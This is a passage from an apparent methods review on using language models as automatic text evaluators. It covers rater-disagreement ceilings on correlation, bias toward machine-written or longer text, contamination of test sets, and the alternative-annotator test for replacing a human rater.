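To see how far such disagreement limits a correlation, suppose that each rating is the sum of a text's average appeal to all possible raters and a random error. Let R₁ be the correlation between two single raters. The average of k raters then has a reliability of

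$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Even an evaluator that knew each text's average appeal exactly would have an expected correlation of only √R_k with the average of k human ratings, where R_k is the reliability of that average. If R₁ is 0.1, the limit is 0.50 with three raters and 0.73 with ten, so a correlation of 0.4 with three such raters could be close to the best possible result.

Disagreement among raters explains much less of the gap on SummEval. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated that the highest possible correlation with the three experts' ratings was 0.85 for relevance, 0.89 for coherence, 0.94 for fluency and 0.98 for consistency. The largest model in that study, Qwen2.5 32B, reached only 0.57 for coherence. These limits may be somewhat too high, because the experts saw one another's scores before the second round and could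 share errors. Even so, most of the gap seems to come from the model.

The formula also assumes that disagreement is random error around a common standard. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs that people often notice the same qualities but value them differently. Seven people compared pairs of chat answers, including 21 pairs chosen because LLM judges had disagreed about which answer was better. On those 21 pairs, the raters agreed with one another 92.8% of the time about individual qualities of the answers, but only 57.6% of the time about which answer was better. Because of how these pairs were chosen, the second figure is weak evidence about ordinary pairs. But if one reader wants detail and another wants a short answer, the average of their ratings may represent neither reader's preference.

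### How disagreement can flatter a model

Disagreement lowers the highest possible correlation, but it can also make a model look as good as a person. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed this by separating the items on which people agreed from those on which they didn't. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each item, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet then did the same task. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha:

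| Items | Share of data | People with one another | Model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the model seems to do slightly better than a person, but this apparent advantage comes entirely from the items the five people disagreed on. On the items where all five gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11% of the time.

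A coin toss can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, their agreement is 0%. A coin toss must match one of them, so its average agreement with the two is 50%.

Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern for relevance on SummEval. Across all summaries, alpha was 0.40 among the experts and 0.38 between their median rating and that of another model, Mistral Large 2. On the 14% of summaries where the experts agreed unanimously, alpha between the experts and the model was still only 0.43.

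The comparison with 1.00 is too strict, because the researchers chose items on which the raters agreed perfectly. A new rater would probably also answer some of them differently, so a fairer test would compare the model with new human raters on the same items. Reporting these items separately is still useful, because errors are easiest to identify where people agree.

Elangovan and colleagues also recommend comparing how the model and the raters use the scale. Mistral Large 2 never gave a summary a 1 for coherence and almost never gave a 5, even though the experts' median rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. A correlation alone would not reveal this mismatch, which would make the model useless for finding summaries that deserve top marks.

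### Agreement with which people?

Most studies on SummEval use the experts' ratings and leave out the crowd workers'. Narayanan compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each group. These are the ranges of Pearson correlations over the four dimensions:

| | Experts' average | Crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts' average | – | 0.01 to 0.07 |
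| One crowd worker | – | 0.61 to 0.63, with the other four |

The same scores would therefore look fairly good in a study that used expert ratings and worthless in one that used crowd workers. A stronger model would not necessarily fix this. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowd workers never got above 0.06.

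The crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well, so they were not answering at random. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings. The system that wrote the summary explained only about 1%, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The crowd ratings are therefore almost useless for choosing between systems, even though the average of the five workers has a reliability of about 0.83 and would pass a standard reliability check.

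Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The study can't show why the groups differed, though only the experts had a second round of rating. It also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. But it shows why a claim of "agreement with humans" should specify which humans and how they did the rating.

### Preference for machine-written text

An evaluator could also agree well with people overall but favor certain authors. Liu and colleagues tested whether G-Eval with GPT-4 prefers text from language models. They used data from an earlier study, for which freelance writers had written high-quality news summaries and annotators had compared them with GPT-3.5's. Liu and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether the annotators had preferred the human-written summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or considered the two equally good.

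GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, even the one where people had preferred the human-written summaries. Its scores did follow people's preferences to some extent, since it scored the human-written summaries higher where people had preferred them than where people had preferred GPT-3.5's.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Good summaries may be hard to compare, since agreement among the annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Or the model may apply the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it judges.

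The low agreement weakens the evidence, because different annotators would probably have put many of the pairs in different groups. The human-written summaries in the first group may therefore not have been much better than GPT-3.5's. But random errors in the grouping can't explain why GPT-4 favored GPT-3.5 in every group. Either many readers would also find GPT-3.5's summaries better, or GPT-4 rates them higher than readers would. The experiment also can't show whether any bias is toward OpenAI's models or toward machine-written text in general, because it included no summaries from other companies' models.

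A stronger test compares the model's preference with people's preference on the same texts. If a model's answers win 50% of comparisons when people judge and 58% when the model itself judges, the quality that people see cannot explain the extra eight points. In Zheng and colleagues' chatbot data, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude v1's was about 25% higher. However, both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to decide whether models prefer their own answers. Length or style could also produce such a difference, even if authorship itself had no effect.

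Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of preference could become more harmful if developers use the scores as a reward in training. If an evaluator slightly overrates formal summaries, a model trained to score well will write more formally, and its scores will rise even if readers see no improvement. The preference may grow if developers then use the new model as the evaluator. Developers have already taken the first step in translation by training systems on metrics such as COMET.

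### Length and formatting

People often prefer longer texts too, so an evaluator that favors length may be matching human raters. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be longer in Nectar, a collection of chat answers, and shorter in another collection, PPE Best-of-K. A preference for length could therefore improve a model's agreement with the Nectar labels and reduce its agreement with the PPE Best-of-K labels.

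One way to test for length bias is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software that uses a language model to write longer and shorter versions of each answer. The software also paraphrases answers, changes their spacing and submits identical copies, then checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. However, the longer versions contain additional explanation, so some of them may deserve higher scores.

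Dev and colleagues tried their software on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On three of the four benchmarks, the judges did worst when only the layout had changed. They were also less reliable at grading student essays from 1 to 6 than at giving yes/no verdicts about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. Most of these tests used just ten texts, so that is four essays out of ten, and the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

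The other approach is to remove the effect of length statistically. The scores from Narayanan's largest judge were related to summary length, and some systems write much longer summaries than others. Differences between systems explained 39.5% of the variation in the judge's scores before correcting for length and 36.9% after. Length therefore explains little of the difference in this judge's scores between systems, although it may still affect the scores of individual summaries.

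### Old texts and changing models

Most of the correlations from 2023 are based on texts by systems much weaker than today's, and outside translation nearly all of those texts are in English. SummEval's summaries, for example, date from 2020 or earlier, and many of their faults are rare in the output of current models. The old correlations may therefore overstate how well the scores match human ratings of new text, as Shen and colleagues' results also suggest.

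Some models may also have trained on the test data, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* about SummEval and MT-Bench, which are both public. A model that remembered the ratings of certain summaries could reproduce them without judging the summaries. Even if it had not seen the ratings, a model could have learned from papers which systems people liked best.

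Researchers can avoid testing LLM evaluators on memorized data by collecting new texts and ratings, as the annual translation contests do. The evaluators still ranked whole systems well in those contests, so memorization can't explain all of their early success. There is less evidence of this kind for summaries and stories.

Chiang and Lee's argument about repeatability has also become weaker. They noted that a provider may update or withdraw a model. OpenAI shut down Davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat their main experiment exactly. Researchers who need to repeat a result years later are safer with a model whose weights they can download and keep.

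Datasets can also become harder to get. By 30 August 2026, Narayanan could no longer download SummEval from its official source without authorization, and used a copy from another research project instead. One widely available version contains only the average score for each summary, so researchers can't use it to measure how much the raters disagreed.

### A test for replacing a rater

Calderon and colleagues propose a test for whether a developer can use a model instead of hiring another rater. It gives a yes/no answer, which a correlation of 0.5 doesn't. The test requires at least three human raters who score the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model's scores or that rater's are closer to the other raters' scores.

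Suppose that raters A, B and C give a summary 4, 5 and 3, and the model gives it 4. The distance from the remaining raters is the root mean squared error:

| Rater left out | Remaining ratings | Model's distance | Left-out rater's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 5 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| B (5) | 4 and 3 | 0.71 | 1.58 | Model |
| C (3) | 4 and 5 | 0.71 | 1.58 | Model |

Over many texts, let ρᶠ be the share on which the model is at least as close as the left-out rater, and ρʰ the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The test then asks whether the rater's advantage, ρʰ − ρᶠ, is significantly smaller than an allowance ε:

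$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single texts. The allowance is included because a model is cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Take an invented case with 100 summaries:

| Rater left out | Model closer | Tie | Rater closer | ρʰ − ρᶠ | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
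|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 28 | 46 | 26 | −0.02 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 25 | −0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

The test makes three comparisons, so it applies a correction that requires smaller p-values. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats B and C and passes, because it needs to beat at least half of the raters. With an allowance of 0.1, neither result is significant after the correction, so the model beats no raters and fails. The same 300 human ratings can therefore support either decision, so researchers should choose the allowance before they see the results.

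With the allowance ε set at 0.2, a model can pass even if it is closer to the consensus somewhat less often than the human raters are. A pass therefore shows that the model is not much worse than a typical rater, which may be enough for a cheap first check but not for evaluating a medical text.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using an allowance of 0.2 for SummEval. With a zero-shot prompt, none of the models passed on SummEval as a whole, and GPT-4o did not win against any of the three experts, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.54. When the researchers tested each dimension separately, most of the models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

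Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped considerably. In repeated samples of 100 ratings, GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of the experts on average with the examples and none without them. The examples seem to have taught the models how the experts used the scale. This test compares the scores themselves, so a model can fail by scoring every summary two points too low, even if it ranks them all correctly. A user who needs only a ranking can convert all the scores to ranks before running the test.

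### When a useless evaluator passes

The test is weak when most texts get the same score. In SummEval, the experts' majority consistency score is 5 for 89% of the summaries. An evaluator that always answers 5 would tie or win on nearly all of them and pass, even though it could never find a factual error.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the lowest correlation with the experts' ratings of the six models, 0.12 over the four dimensions, but it was the only one to pass on consistency. It gave mostly 5s, as the experts did, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

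Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each text by 1 divided by the share of texts with the same majority score. A summary with a 5 then gets a weight of 1/0.89, or 1.1, and one with a 2 gets 1/0.07, or 14.3. This gives each of the four scores that occur the same total influence, so the 5s make up a quarter of the result instead of 89%. A simpler safeguard is to run the test on an evaluator that always gives the most common score. If that evaluator also passes, the model's pass is weak evidence that it can replace human raters.

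Weak human raters also make the test easier, so researchers should report how well their raters agreed. Because the model only has to match these raters, the result doesn't apply to a group with different standards, such as SummEval's crowd workers.

Many datasets don't have the same raters for every text. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a version of the replacement test for these datasets. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each text, replaces one with the model's rating, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the replacement doesn't reduce agreement by significantly more than an allowed margin. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

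### Whether the scores measure the right thing

A model's scores can agree with human ratings and still measure the wrong thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* explains this with a distinction from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Studies of LLM evaluators have mostly relied on convergent validity, which is agreement with a measure researchers already trust, such as human ratings. If those ratings are not valid, agreement with them is weak evidence that the model's scores are.

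The paper's main example is fluency on SummEval. One study of LLM evaluators used the original definition of fluency, another used a new one, and a third gave the model no definition. The experts had seen five summaries at a time, while the models were given only one or two. All three studies used the same human ratings as the standard, but their correlations don't describe the same task.

Another way to check validity is to test whether the scores predict something that people need from the text. For example, people could read only a summary and then answer questions about the full article. If summaries with higher relevance scores led to more correct answers, that would be better evidence than another correlation with ratings from 1 to 5.

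### How often researchers check

Most researchers who use an LLM evaluator don't report even a basic comparison with human ratings. Yang and colleagues reviewed conference papers on text generation and found that the share using an LLM evaluator rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

Between 2020 and 2025, 679 of the papers used an LLM evaluator. Of these, 246 had no human evaluation at all. The other 433 had both, but only 254 compared the two, which is 59% of the papers that could have done so and 37% of all those with an LLM evaluator. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of under 8%, but that counts every paper in the review, including the many that never used an LLM evaluator.)

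Some of the remaining papers may have relied on earlier tests of the same evaluator. That is reasonable only if the texts, the prompt and the quality being judged are similar to those in the earlier tests, which few studies show. In 76% of the 179 papers that included both human and model evaluations but did not compare them, people and the model had rated at least one of the same qualities. Comparing them would probably have required no new ratings.
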